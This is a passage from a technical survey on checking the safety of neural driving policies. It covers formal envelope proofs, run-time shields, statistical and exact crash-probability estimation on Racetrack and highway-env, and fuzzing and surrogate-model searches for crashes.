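Network size is another limit, because in the worst case each extra ReLU neuron doubles the work. The largest networks Teuber and colleagues analysed were eight aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 270 neurons each. For an intruder in level flight, N3V proved two of them safe and listed between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions for each of the other six.

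### Forbidden outputs for a parking agent

Some researchers check decisions without a proven envelope. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used the verifier Marabou on an agent that parks successfully in 96% of attempts in the CARLA simulator. The agent takes in 61 LiDAR rays and some vehicle signals, from the last five time steps.

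The researchers chose three tight situations from successful runs and defined two risky output ranges for each. For a car between two parked vehicles, one range was at least 90% throttle with a sharp left turn. Using the verifier Marabou, they found that the agent produced no outputs in any of the six ranges. When they added noise to the LiDAR readings, violations appeared, including in 11% of cases for the sharp left turn. With heavy noise, the agent often stayed still instead, although it had never trained with noise.

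These results support a much weaker conclusion than the cruise control certificate does. Each check started from a recorded situation, and Bellotti and colleagues leave checking ranges of inputs to future work. With the inputs fixed, simply running the network would show whether its output is in the risky range. The researchers also set the risky ranges by trial in the simulator, so an output outside them is not necessarily safe.

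### Thousands of unsafe regions on a simulated highway

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, dropped the assumption that the front car keeps a constant speed. Their envelope lets the front car brake or accelerate at any time within its limits, and they proved in KeYmaera X that the envelope prevents collisions in a single lane over unlimited time. They worked on a shared case study based on highway-env, a simple traffic simulator often used for reinforcement learning.

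A network with two layers of 256 neurons was trained to choose between braking, idling and accelerating. It never crashed in 1,000 simulations of the default traffic. NCubeV then took 3.6 hours to check it for two cars and returned 14,917 regions with unsafe decisions.

Each region comes with a representative input from which the team could start a simulation. In the default traffic they observed 538 crashes, and braking would have prevented every one. When they made the front car brake as hard as it could, they observed 3,593 crashes.

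In a separate experiment, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. These runs started from states drawn from everywhere the envelope defines as safe, not from the list of unsafe regions. In each run, the front car made an emergency stop and the network's own car was limited to its weakest guaranteed braking. A car that braked in time would have avoided every crash. The network had hardly ever met such an emergency in training, and it had trained with stronger brakes. The result is therefore not a crash rate for normal traffic, where the same network had no crashes.

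The team traced the failures largely to differences between the written specification and the simulator:

- In the specification, "faster" and "slower" change the acceleration directly. The agents supplied with the case study used a setting in which these actions change a target speed instead. A car at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s that chooses "slower" gets a new target of 15 m/s and speeds up. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting before they trained their own networks.
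- The simulated drivers follow a model designed for studying congestion, and they rarely brake hard. The specification allows full braking at any time.
- The simulator always gives the network's car full braking power, while the specification guarantees only a lower value.
- The simulator seems to start its runs from a small part of the permitted states.
- The simulator moves the cars in discrete time steps, while the proof assumes continuous motion.

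The team then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and made the front car start an emergency stop with a 15% probability at each decision. This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking car ahead, but NCubeV found 11,059 unsafe regions when it checked the network for two to five cars. Simulations started from these regions ended in 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with the front car braking.

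In 181 and 40 of these cases respectively, the car crashed even if it braked fully from the start, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time step caused these crashes, and they disappeared with finer steps. In almost all cases, though, the crash caused by the network itself remained.

Prebet and colleagues conclude that the current version of highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They assumed the specification was correct, but admit that in other projects the model could be wrong instead. Either way, the attempt at proof exposed the differences, whereas a team that only trained and tested in the simulator would have seen 1,000 runs without a crash.

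### Unsafe decisions that do not end in a crash

One objection is that a decision can break the rule without doing harm. In the worked example, the follower that accelerates is in danger only if the front car brakes. If the front car holds its speed for that second, the gap shrinks to 42.5 m, and the front car would stop 67.5 m ahead of the follower if it then braked. The follower needs 62.5 m to stop, so it can still recover by braking at the next decision.

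The filtering step does not address this objection, because it removes regions where the network never broke the rule but keeps unsafe decisions that would turn out harmless. The simulations address it partly. If each region contributed one run, about 4% of the first highway network's regions led to a crash in default traffic and 24% did when the front car braked. For the second network, the shares were 44% and 79%. Thousands of the listed decisions therefore led to crashes, but most of those listed for the first network did not in these runs.

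Advocates of listing every unsafe decision can reply that a harmless outcome depended on what the other driver did, and a policy should not rely on that. This is right for a guarantee over unlimited time, since any unsafe decision invalidates the reasoning behind the guarantee. The list is less helpful to an engineer deciding what to repair first, because it contains no probabilities and may include states that the policy never reaches on its own.

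The number of regions does not measure danger, because each region corresponds to one pattern of active neurons, and a larger network can cut the same unsafe area into more pieces. The second highway check also covered more cars than the first. The fall from 14,917 regions to 11,059 therefore does not show that the second network was safer.

### Guarding the policy instead of mending it

Other researchers would leave the network unchanged and check its actions while the car is driving. They can use the same formula as the verifier, but only have to evaluate it for one state and one action at a time, which takes a few arithmetic operations however large the network is.

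Prebet and colleagues tried two versions. A run-time monitor checks the network's action and replaces it with one from a proven backup controller if it breaks the rule. A shield first works out which actions are safe and lets the network choose only among those. Engineers can also use a shield during training. The team tested both on the first highway network, with 1,000 simulations for each entry in this table:

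| | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, default traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward, default traffic | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Crashes, front car braking | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward, front car braking | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

The shield and the monitor both prevented every crash. The shield did not reduce the reward in default traffic, while the monitor reduced it slightly. Retraining the network had also prevented the crashes in the braking test, but it left more than 11,000 unsafe regions. Based on these results, anyone who needs this particular network to drive safely soon should add a shield.

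Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, built a guard for the agents supplied with the same case study. It orders the car to brake whenever the gap is smaller than the distance given by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published model of safe driving:

$$d = \max\left\{0,\; v_e T + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}T^2 + \frac{(v_e+a_{\max}T)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right\}$$

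This guard uses the braking rule above but always assumes the follower accelerates at its maximum, $a_{\max}$, until the next decision. With the numbers in the worked example and $a_{\max}$ = 5 m/s², the required gap is 60 m. At 45 m the guard would brake, although holding speed for another second is also safe. A guard that checks the chosen action interferes less.

A guard depends on the same assumptions as the proof. Bombarda and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees a safe state in every situation at run time, because the car may observe its surroundings too rarely or another vehicle may appear suddenly. The safe distance can also be longer than the distance the car can see, which is 200 m in this simulator.

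Prebet and colleagues had a related problem. Their kind of shield normally works only while the observed motion matches the model that was proven safe, but the simulator deviated from that model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most states. They relaxed the check to test only whether the car was still in a safe state, and they also had to widen the permitted range of speeds. The shielded car had no crashes in their tests, but the proof no longer fully covers it.

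A shield also needs the gap to the car ahead and both cars' speeds at every decision. In highway-env, the simulator supplies these directly. For a driving model that takes in camera images, a separate perception system has to supply them, and if that system misses the car ahead, the shield will let the network accelerate.

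## The case for estimating crash probability region by region

A list of unsafe decisions contains no probabilities, so advocates of estimation run the policy and measure how often it crashes. The result is a probability with a known margin of error, and the network's size and architecture hardly matter because the method doesn't analyse the network. Repeating the estimate for each region of the map shows where the policy is weak and by how much, whereas a verdict of "unsafe" would be the same for a track with one bad bend and a track where the car crashes everywhere.

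Statistical model checking estimates the probability of a property from random simulations, with a stated error. *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Zarei, Wang and Pajic, applies it to neural controllers because exhaustive searches of the state space do not scale to real systems. Gros and colleagues at Saarland University developed a version for neural policies in an MDP, called deep statistical model checking (DSMC).

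### From one cell to a heat map

DSMC works as follows:

1. The tester writes the MDP in Jani, a modelling language that several verification tools can read, and states a property, such as "the car eventually crashes".
2. The tester picks a start state, for example the car standing still in one cell of the track.
3. A program called modes passes the current state to the network, which returns an action. This settles the choice that the MDP leaves open.
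4. The program draws the next state at random, using the probabilities in the MDP. On a slippery track, this is where an acceleration may fail.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the car crashes, reaches the goal or has made 10,000 moves. The limit is necessary because a car that drives in circles would never finish.
6. The program repeats the whole run many times. The fraction of runs that end in a crash is the estimate for that cell.

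The tester then colours the cell by its result and moves on to the next. If the network picks an action that the MDP doesn't allow in the current state, the program records in the results that the policy has stalled. The program needs to store only the current state and a few counts, however many states the model has.

### How many runs an estimate needs

Let $p$ be the true crash probability from a cell and $\hat p$ the fraction of crashes in $k$ runs. Okamoto proved in 1959 that $\hat p$ is unlikely to be too high by $\varepsilon$ or more:

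$$P(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$$

The same limit applies to estimates that are too low, so the chance of an error of at least $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. If the tester accepts a chance $\delta$ of such an error, solving $2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2} \le \delta$ for $k$ gives

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Gros and colleagues used an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ at 95% confidence, so $\delta = 0.05$. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.689, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. Raising the confidence to 99% would take 26,492 runs, while halving the error to 0.005 at 95% confidence would take 73,778.

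The 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately. The Barto-big track has 30 × 33 = 990 cells, so up to about 50 of them could be wrong by more than 0.01. The formula requires 52,933 runs per cell for 95% confidence in all of them at once.

Okamoto's number is the same whatever the crash probability is, which makes it wasteful. The results of single runs vary most when the car crashes half the time, and hardly at all when it almost always crashes or almost never does. Their variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. The usual normal approximation gives these rough numbers of runs for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence:

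| True crash probability | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,600 |
| 0.1 | 3,500 |
| 0.05 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 400 |

In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) advise against using Okamoto's bound to estimate probabilities at all. The Clopper-Pearson interval and the Wilson interval with a continuity correction are better, and need only about 9,700 runs in the worst case.

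### Stopping early without cheating

An adaptive method updates the estimate as results come in and stops once it is precise enough. It saves the most runs in cells where the car nearly always or nearly never crashes. But stopping early can invalidate the stated confidence.

The simplest adaptive method recomputes the textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/k}$, after every run. If none of the first 50 runs crashes, $\hat p$ is zero and so is the width of the interval. The method would then stop and report a crash probability of zero, even though a policy that crashes in 2% of runs has a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without a crash.

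Budde and colleagues call a method sound if, for any true value, its intervals contain that value at least as often as the stated confidence level. They tested a textbook interval on a small model in which an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 determined the average. With 500 runs, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 39% of the time, because most sets of runs did not include the rare outcome. Many existing tools use unsound methods by default.

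One sound way to save runs is to work in two steps. If 1,000 trial runs show that the crash probability is below 0.1, the tester can plan for a worst case of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and about 4,000 further runs are enough. The trial runs use up part of the permitted error, so the second step must be slightly stricter.

In the Saarland experiments the number of runs varied from cell to cell, so the program was stopping adaptively. It probably used Chen's method, which was then the default when the user specified an error. Budde and colleagues found no failures of this method in their experiments, but nobody has fully proved it sound, and they have since made the corrected Wilson interval the default.

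### Crash maps of three tracks

Gros and colleagues mapped crash probability on three standard tracks, Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring. For each, they took the network with the highest return, let accelerations fail 20% of the time and started the car at rest in each cell. On Barto-small, the crash probability was below 0.1 in most cells. On Barto-big and Ring, it was above 0.5 over significant parts of each track.

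The map of Barto-small also had a patch of higher risk in the left turn before the goal. Similar maps of goal probability showed that one network on Ring had learned only one of two routes.

Crash probability generally rose with distance from the goal. The value in a cell is the probability of crashing anywhere on the rest of the route, so it can be higher far from the goal even if the policy drives equally well everywhere. Suppose a track has three bends and the car crashes at each with probability 0.1. The crash probability is then 0.27 at the start, 0.19 after the first bend and 0.10 after the second. An engineer can find a weak bend by looking for places where the value falls sharply from one stretch of track to the next.

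### A stress test on a more slippery road

A crash map doesn't show how much of the risk was avoidable. In the stress test mentioned earlier, Gros and colleagues took a network trained on Barto-big with 20% of accelerations failing and ran it with 50% failing. For a car that has to brake, this raises the chance of two failed attempts in a row from 4% to 25%.

A second program, mcsta, used the whole MDP to compute the optimal probability of reaching the goal. The network's probability was below this optimum everywhere except near the goal line, so the slippery road alone does not explain its failures. An engineer with maps of both probabilities could reject the network and ask for retraining, or relax the test.

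The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because mcsta computed the optimum for the 50% road while the network had trained for the 20% road. The gap therefore reflects both poor driving and the mismatch in training. An optimal map for 20% noise would help to separate the two.

### What a map costs

Gros and colleagues also saved networks at several points in training and timed the analysis of each. The analysis was quick for barely trained networks, slow for half-trained ones, and quick again for well-trained ones. Variance in the outcomes of runs explains most of this pattern. A barely trained network nearly always crashes and a well-trained one nearly always reaches the goal, so a few runs are enough to estimate the crash probability. A half-trained network crashes on some runs and reaches the goal on others, so the estimate takes more runs.

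The same pattern appeared within a single map. On a finer version of Barto-big, the team compared a weak network with a good one. The weak network was much quicker to analyse than the good one near the starting line, where it rarely reached the goal. In the first bend, where its results varied, it sometimes took at least ten times as long.

Training a network to an error of 0.01 takes few resources, partly because that error is coarse. At that precision, an engineer can't reliably tell a crash probability of 0.1% from one of 0.9%, which is nine times as high.

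The neural policies were no harder to analyse than a hand-written rule that brakes near a wall and otherwise accelerates towards the goal. The rule needed more runs because it took more risks and its results varied more.

They tested how computing time grows with the size of the model by dividing each cell of Barto-big into up to 25 smaller ones and training five networks for each size. The largest model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per cell hardly increased, but the time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map, mainly because each run took more steps. The number of cells also grew, from 990 to 24,750. The whole study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on a single processor. Since no run depends on another, many machines can share the work.

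The total of 150 million states hardly affects how difficult the problem is for a simulation, which visits one state at a time. The larger maps are also finer versions of the same problem, with the same four state variables and no traffic. The study shows that DSMC can handle longer drives, but doesn't test it on more complicated ones.

### When crashes are rare

If the crash probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no crash in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest crash probability that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

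$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 runs without a crash, the crash probability could still be 1%. After 18,445, it could still be 0.016%, or about one in 6,000. Showing that a car crashes less than once in a million drives would take three million runs without a crash from each cell on the map.

Measuring a small probability takes even more runs than showing that it is small. To estimate a crash probability of one in 1,000 to within 5% of its value, a tester needs about 1.5 million runs.

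Advocates can reply that engineers often only need to know whether the crash probability is below some limit. Budde and colleagues recommend the sequential probability ratio test for this. After every run, the test compares the hypothesis that the crash probability is just above the limit with the hypothesis that it is just below, and it stops when the evidence clearly favours one of them. If the car crashes far more often than the limit allows, the test finishes quickly. A car that never crashes still has to complete enough runs, $n$, for roughly $3/n$ to be smaller than the limit before it can pass.

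They can also reply that the main use of a map is to find weak regions, where crashes are common by definition. A bend where the car crashes in 30% of runs stands out after a few dozen runs. This is a good argument for using DSMC during development, but it doesn't help anyone who has to show that a finished policy is safe enough for the road.

### What the starting states leave out

The published maps start the car at rest in every cell. A car that enters the same cell at high speed is in a different state and may be unable to stop. The original Barto-big has fewer than 1,000 cells, while even the smaller models in the scaling study had millions of states. Runs from rest pass through many states in which the car is moving, but the map records each result under the cell where the run began. DSMC can start from any state, so a tester could draw a separate map for each speed and direction. Each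 extra map would take about as much computation as the first.

A simulation also needs a probability for everything the policy doesn't decide. In Racetrack, that is only whether an acceleration fails. In traffic, the tester also has to specify how often the car in front brakes hard, which a control envelope doesn't require. The result can depend almost entirely on this number, as it did for Prebet and colleagues' first highway network.

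### Policies in ordinary simulators

The need for a formal model is probably the greater obstacle in practice. Most simulators are ordinary programs, and nobody has written down their probabilities of moving from one state to another.

One response is to train the policy on a formal model from the beginning. MoGym, a toolbox by several members of the Saarland team, makes Jani models available through Gymnasium, the standard interface between training programs and simulated environments. The policy trains on the same model that DSMC later analyses. This should prevent mismatches between specification and simulator like those in the highway study, but somebody still has to write the model.

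*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and brought statistical model checking to ordinary simulators. Sampling only requires a program that can produce a next state, so the tester doesn't need to know the probabilities behind it. PyDSMC therefore works with any simulator that has a Gymnasium interface. The user describes the property to check in a short piece of code and sets either the maximum error or a limit on runs or time. The tool then chooses a statistical method.

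One of its test problems was ProcGrid Traffic Gym, an extension of Racetrack with randomly generated tracks and optional ice, sand and traffic. The policy reached the goal in 84% of runs and crashed into a wall in 8%. The whole evaluation, including returns and run lengths, took about two minutes.

Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues also used PyDSMC to check how well training curves measure a policy. On Racetrack and on a grid navigation task, the average return during training mostly lay outside the 95% interval from separate test runs. The network version with the best training score performed substantially worse than the best version from the same training run. Training scores include random exploratory actions, are based on few runs and combine results from a policy that keeps changing. The two measures agreed in some cases, but an engineer can only find that out by doing the separate test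 runs.

An ordinary simulator, unlike a formal model, doesn't provide transition probabilities. Without them, testers can't compute the optimal policy, so they can't tell avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. A regional map also depends on starting the simulator from states the tester chooses, and Gymnasium doesn't require simulators to support this. The 8% above is an average over random tracks, so there could still be one type of bend where the car usually crashes.

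PyDSMC also uses unsound methods by default. Its normal-approximation interval has zero width when no run has crashed, so the Clopper-Pearson interval is a better choice for studying rare crashes, though that interval needed about twice as many runs in the developers' experiments.

### Computing the probability exactly

A program can avoid sampling error by solving the equations for the crash probability. Gross and Spieker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this with Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker. Their program starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its action, and adds every state that could come next. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. This produces a Markov chain containing only the states the policy can reach, and Storm computes the crash probability from it. As in DSMC, the program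 only has to run the network, so the number of neurons doesn't limit the method.

Their policies choose at random between several actions, so the program weights each transition by the probability of the action that leads to it. The table gives the results for three small games:

| Game | Property | States | Transitions | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Crosses the road safely | 496 | 2,000 | 0.70 | 11 s |
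| Avoidance | Hits an obstacle within 100 steps | 15,625 | 892,165 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |
| Crazy Climber | Is hit by a falling object | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1.00 | 1,313 s |

Building the chain took nearly all the time. An older shortcut follows only the most probable action in each state. It took 146 seconds on Crazy Climber but gave a collision probability of 0 instead of 1, because it ignored the rarer actions that caused all the collisions.

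Exact calculation takes no more effort for a crash with a probability of one in a billion than for a common one. A single calculation can also give the crash probability for every state in the chain, which amounts to a complete heat map for all speeds. But the program has to store the whole chain, and the method requires a formal model, a finite number of states and actions, and a policy without memory.

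For the original Barto-big track, exact calculation is probably the better choice. The program mcsta had already found the best possible policy there, which is harder than evaluating one fixed policy. DSMC is most useful when the model is too large to store or when an engineer needs values for only a few starting states.

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, try to prove results for models that are too large to enumerate. Their program groups states that satisfy the same simple conditions, then computes the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state in this smaller model, which is an upper bound for the real one. It then checks whether the dangerous paths exist in the real model. If they do, they provide a lower bound. If they don't, the program divides the groups further and tries again. The bounds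 cover the worst starting state and the worst outcome of any event that has no stated probability, so the method could in principle handle an unpredictable driver.

So far the method has been applied only to stacking blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages. It finished 16 of 32 problems within limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. For a network with two layers of 32 neurons, it found in 33 seconds that the probability of putting too many blocks on the table was between 0.25 and 0.27. On several other problems it could only establish that the probability was between 0.1 and 1.

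Vinzent and colleagues also gave the same problems to Storm and four other general-purpose model checkers, with each network written into the model as arithmetic. Storm solved one problem, in 180 seconds, and the others solved none. Querying the network from outside, as Gross and Spieker do, would avoid the arithmetic, but the full state spaces of these problems are also too large to enumerate. Sampling would still produce an estimate for any one starting state, provided the tester could assign a probability to every event the policy doesn't control.

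## The case for searching directly for crashes

The better a policy drives, the less an engineer learns from a typical run. If a car crashes once in 1,000 runs, the other 999 only confirm that it usually drives well. Advocates of falsification, the search for a counterexample, would rather use those runs to test situations where the policy is likely to fail. One crash disproves the claim that a policy never crashes, with no need for a confidence interval.

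Search also has fewer requirements than the other approaches. It needs only a simulator that can start a run in a chosen situation, and works without equations of motion, a proven envelope or a table of transition probabilities. The policy can be a large network that takes in camera images, and the simulator can be the one it trained in. Engineers can also use the crashes it finds as training data.

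### A search loop on a small example

Fuzzing is a way of testing software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, often slightly altered versions of earlier ones. For a driving policy, the tester alters the start of a run, such as the positions of the cars. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, built a fuzzer called CureFuzz, which works like this:

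1. Run the policy from random starting situations for two hours and keep these situations as seeds.
2. Score every seed, then draw one at random, with a probability proportional to its score.
3. Change the seed slightly. In the CARLA simulator, this means moving and turning the cars a little. Discard the result if it is illegal or begins with a collision.
4. Run the policy from the new situation.
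5. If the policy crashes, save the situation as a counterexample. If it doesn't, keep the situation as a new seed if the run was unusual or earned a lower return than the run it came from. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 2 until 12 hours have passed.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle, and its policy waits one second before braking at 5 m/s². At speed $v$ the car needs $v + v^2/10$ metres to stop. Each test consists of a starting gap and a speed, and the margin is the gap left when the car stops. The search starts with three seeds:

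| Seed | Gap | Speed | Stopping distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 m | 10 m/s | 20 m | 60 m |
| B | 60 m | 15 m/s | 37.5 m | 22.5 m |
| C | 55 m | 18 m/s | 50.4 m | 4.6 m |

If the return $r$ is the margin divided by 100 and the score is $e^{-5r}$, the seeds score 0.05, 0.32 and 0.79, so the program picks C in 68% of draws. Say it picks C and shortens the gap to 53 m. The car stops with 2.6 m to spare, which is less than before, so this situation becomes seed D. The program then picks D and changes the gap to 51 m and the speed to 18.5 m/s. The car now needs 52.7 m to stop, so it crashes. It would have needed only 34 m if it had braked at once, so the crash was avoidable.

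The search needed two more runs after the first three to find a crash. If gaps range from 40 to 100 m and speeds from 5 to 20 m/s, random testing would find one about once in 21 runs. The search does better here because the margin shrinks steadily as the tests approach the failure region, so it can use each near miss to choose which direction to try next.

### Adding novelty

A search that follows only the return tends to find the same crash again and again. CureFuzz therefore also favours unfamiliar situations. It uses two small networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other trains to reproduce its outputs on every state that the search visits. The second network makes small errors on familiar states and larger ones on new states, so its average error over a run measures how novel the run is. The full score of a seed is

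$$E = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma \rho$$

Here $r$ is the return, $i$ is the novelty and $\rho$ is how far the end of the run shifts when the start changes slightly. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set their relative weights.

That balance can nearly cancel novelty's effect on which seeds are drawn. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) reran CureFuzz with $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 1$. If $i$ lies between 0 and 1, the novelty term varies only between 1 and 1.01 with these settings. In the example above, this term would cut C's share of the draws from 68% to about 43%, but it would hardly favour unusual seeds over familiar ones. Novelty would still affect which situations become seeds in step 5.

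He and colleagues tested two CARLA policies that drive from camera images. They averaged the number of crashes over five 12-hour searches:

| Policy | CureFuzz | MDPFuzz | G-Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 295 | 120 | 158 |
| Imitation learning | 181 | 86 | 113 |

MDPFuzz, an earlier fuzzer, also uses returns and novelty to guide its search. G-Model generates tests with a diffusion model. On a different task, in which three agents must avoid one another, G-Model found more than twice as many crashes as CureFuzz, mostly near the edge of the permitted area.

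### Learning from crashes during training

A policy crashes often while it is still learning, and the training program can record every crash. Uesato and colleagues used these records to train a failure predictor for a simulated driver that crashed about once in 1,000 random episodes. Such a predictor is called a surrogate because the search uses it instead of the simulator to choose which tests to run.

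INDAGO, which Biagiola and Tonella describe in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2024), searches for starting configurations that make a policy fail. It records the starting configuration of every training episode and whether the policy failed, then trains a small network to predict failure from the configuration alone. A genetic algorithm or a hill climber then alters configurations that failed in training to raise the predicted chance of failure. INDAGO runs only the finished candidates in the simulator.

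A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and makes new ones by combining and altering the best. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) presents STARLA, a tool that applies this method to whole episodes instead of starting configurations. STARLA groups states using the policy's Q-values and represents each episode as a list of the groups it visited. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then uses this list to estimate the chance that the episode ends in an unsafe state.

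Zolfagharian distinguishes unsafe behaviour, such as running a red light, from a low return, such as arriving late. A car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner and earn a higher return, which is a good reason to predict failures directly instead of looking for low returns. But Zolfagharian's method, STARLA, needs Q-values, which an imitation policy doesn't have. Its two test problems, balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley, were also far simpler than traffic.

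### Simulating the test inside a learned model

INDAGO's surrogate never sees what happens between the start of an episode and its end. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use the rest of the training log as well, which contains every observation and action. They train a world model, a network that predicts the next observation, the policy's next action, and whether the episode ends there and in failure. Starting from a new configuration, the program runs several episodes inside this model without using the simulator or the policy. The score of one episode is

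$$s = \sum_t P(\text{episode ends at step } t)\;\hat y_t$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the predicted chance that an ending at step $t$ is a failure. Suppose the model predicts that an episode still running at steps 1, 2 and 3 will end there with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and that $\hat y_t$ is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The episode then ends at these steps with probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and the score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.135 = 0.56. The program averages this over all the episodes it runs from that configuration.

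Xu and colleagues also found two faults in how earlier studies counted failures. Some labels were out of date because they recorded how the policy had behaved during training. When the final policy reran the tests, at least 71 of the 132 recorded failures on a parking task became successes. On DonkeyCar, where a simulated car follows a track using camera images, 10% of the rerun tests changed label in one direction or the other.

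The other fault was that searches starting from known failures often returned them unchanged. In one DonkeyCar experiment, about 37 of 50 proposed tests ended in failure, but 33 of these were exact copies of tests in the training log. Counts that include such copies are a poor measure of how well a tool discovers new failures.

With copies excluded, DreamTest's best version found an average of 14.5 new failures in 50 simulator runs on the parking task, compared with 11.2 for the best other surrogate. On DonkeyCar it found 12.2, compared with 6.8. Random testing found fewer than one on either task. DreamTest used ten world models together to get these results, and the best search method differed between tasks. The definition of "new" is also loose, since a test counts as new if any of its settings differs from a recorded failure in the fourth decimal place.

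The comparison is in simulator runs and leaves out the time spent on training and search. Random testing found about one parking failure per 100 runs, so it would need roughly 1,450 runs to find 14.5 failures. Training ten world models one after another takes about 200 minutes, and the search takes up to another hour. Searching with the world models therefore saves time only if a simulator run takes longer than about ten seconds. Detailed driving simulators can easily take that long, but Racetrack doesn't. But the world models can be reused, so repeated searches on the same policy would lower this threshold.

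A more accurate surrogate can also make a search worse. On DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm found 3.8 new failures with DreamTest, fewer than with two of the less accurate surrogates. Xu and colleagues suggest that the world model located the known failures so precisely that the search never moved away from them. Scoring 3,000 new configurations instead, then testing the 50 with the highest scores, produced the 12.2 failures above.

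### Starting with the hardest tests

Returns can't guide the search for failures if every successful run earns the same return. This is the case in Cart Pole, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart and earns one point per step up to a fixed limit. Lin and colleagues instead use what people already know about a task. For example, a pole that starts with a strong lean on a fast cart is hard to balance, so the failures probably lie near the edges of the permitted settings. Their method, Priority Random Testing (PRT), starts near those edges and then spreads its tests as evenly as it can.

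Suppose a test has one setting between 0 and 1, and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. PRT next tests close to 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test. It then tests close to 0.5, the midpoint of the widest gap, which is only 0.2 from the nearest earlier test. When a test has several settings, PRT first chooses a value for the setting with the widest gap. It then chooses a value for the next setting by looking only at earlier tests with a similar value for the first. If the hardest tests are not at the edges, the tester supplies a formula that moves the search to where they are.

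Lin and colleagues compared the methods on four well-trained policies. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions:

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | PRT | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 |
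| Humanoid | 112 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 |

On the first two tasks, both fuzzers needed more tests than random testing to find a first failure, even though the counts leave out the 2,000 successful runs that each fuzzer received as seeds. This is consistent with the CARLA results, where He and colleagues counted all the crashes found in 12 hours, because a fuzzer can be slow to find its first failure and then quickly find many more like it.

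On Mountain Car, the task of driving out of a valley, Lin and colleagues guessed slightly wrong about where the policy would fail. They expected failures when the car starts at rest in the middle, but the failures were to one side. Returns were low all around the failures, so MDPFuzz found them much sooner. On the Humanoid task, PRT's lead over CureFuzz could be due to chance.

None of the four tasks involves traffic. For CARLA, Lin and colleagues suggest that more vehicles make a test harder, which is reasonable but doesn't determine where to put them. They also found isolated failures in easy parts of the range, which only the evenly spread tests could reach.

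### Going back to the last safe state

The mistake that leads to a crash may come well before the impact. Suppose a Racetrack car drives along a corridor one cell wide on a dry track, where accelerations never fail. The last free cell is 15, and the car starts at rest in cell 0. This is its run:

| Step | Acceleration | Speed | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | +1 | 3 | 6 |
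| 4 | +1 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | −1 | 3 | 13 |
| 6 | −1 | 2 | 15 |
| 7 | −1 | 1 | 16 (crash) |

A program can go back from the crash one step at a time and check whether any sequence of actions could still have prevented it. After steps 6, 5 and 4, no sequence could. After step 3, the car was in cell 6 at speed 3, and full braking would have stopped it in cell 9. Holding its speed for one more step would also have been safe. The policy's mistake was therefore accelerating at step 4, after which it braked as hard as possible but could no longer avoid the crash. Rewinding by a fixed time, as Nishiyama and colleagues did, might not go back far enough to reach this point, or might go back too far.

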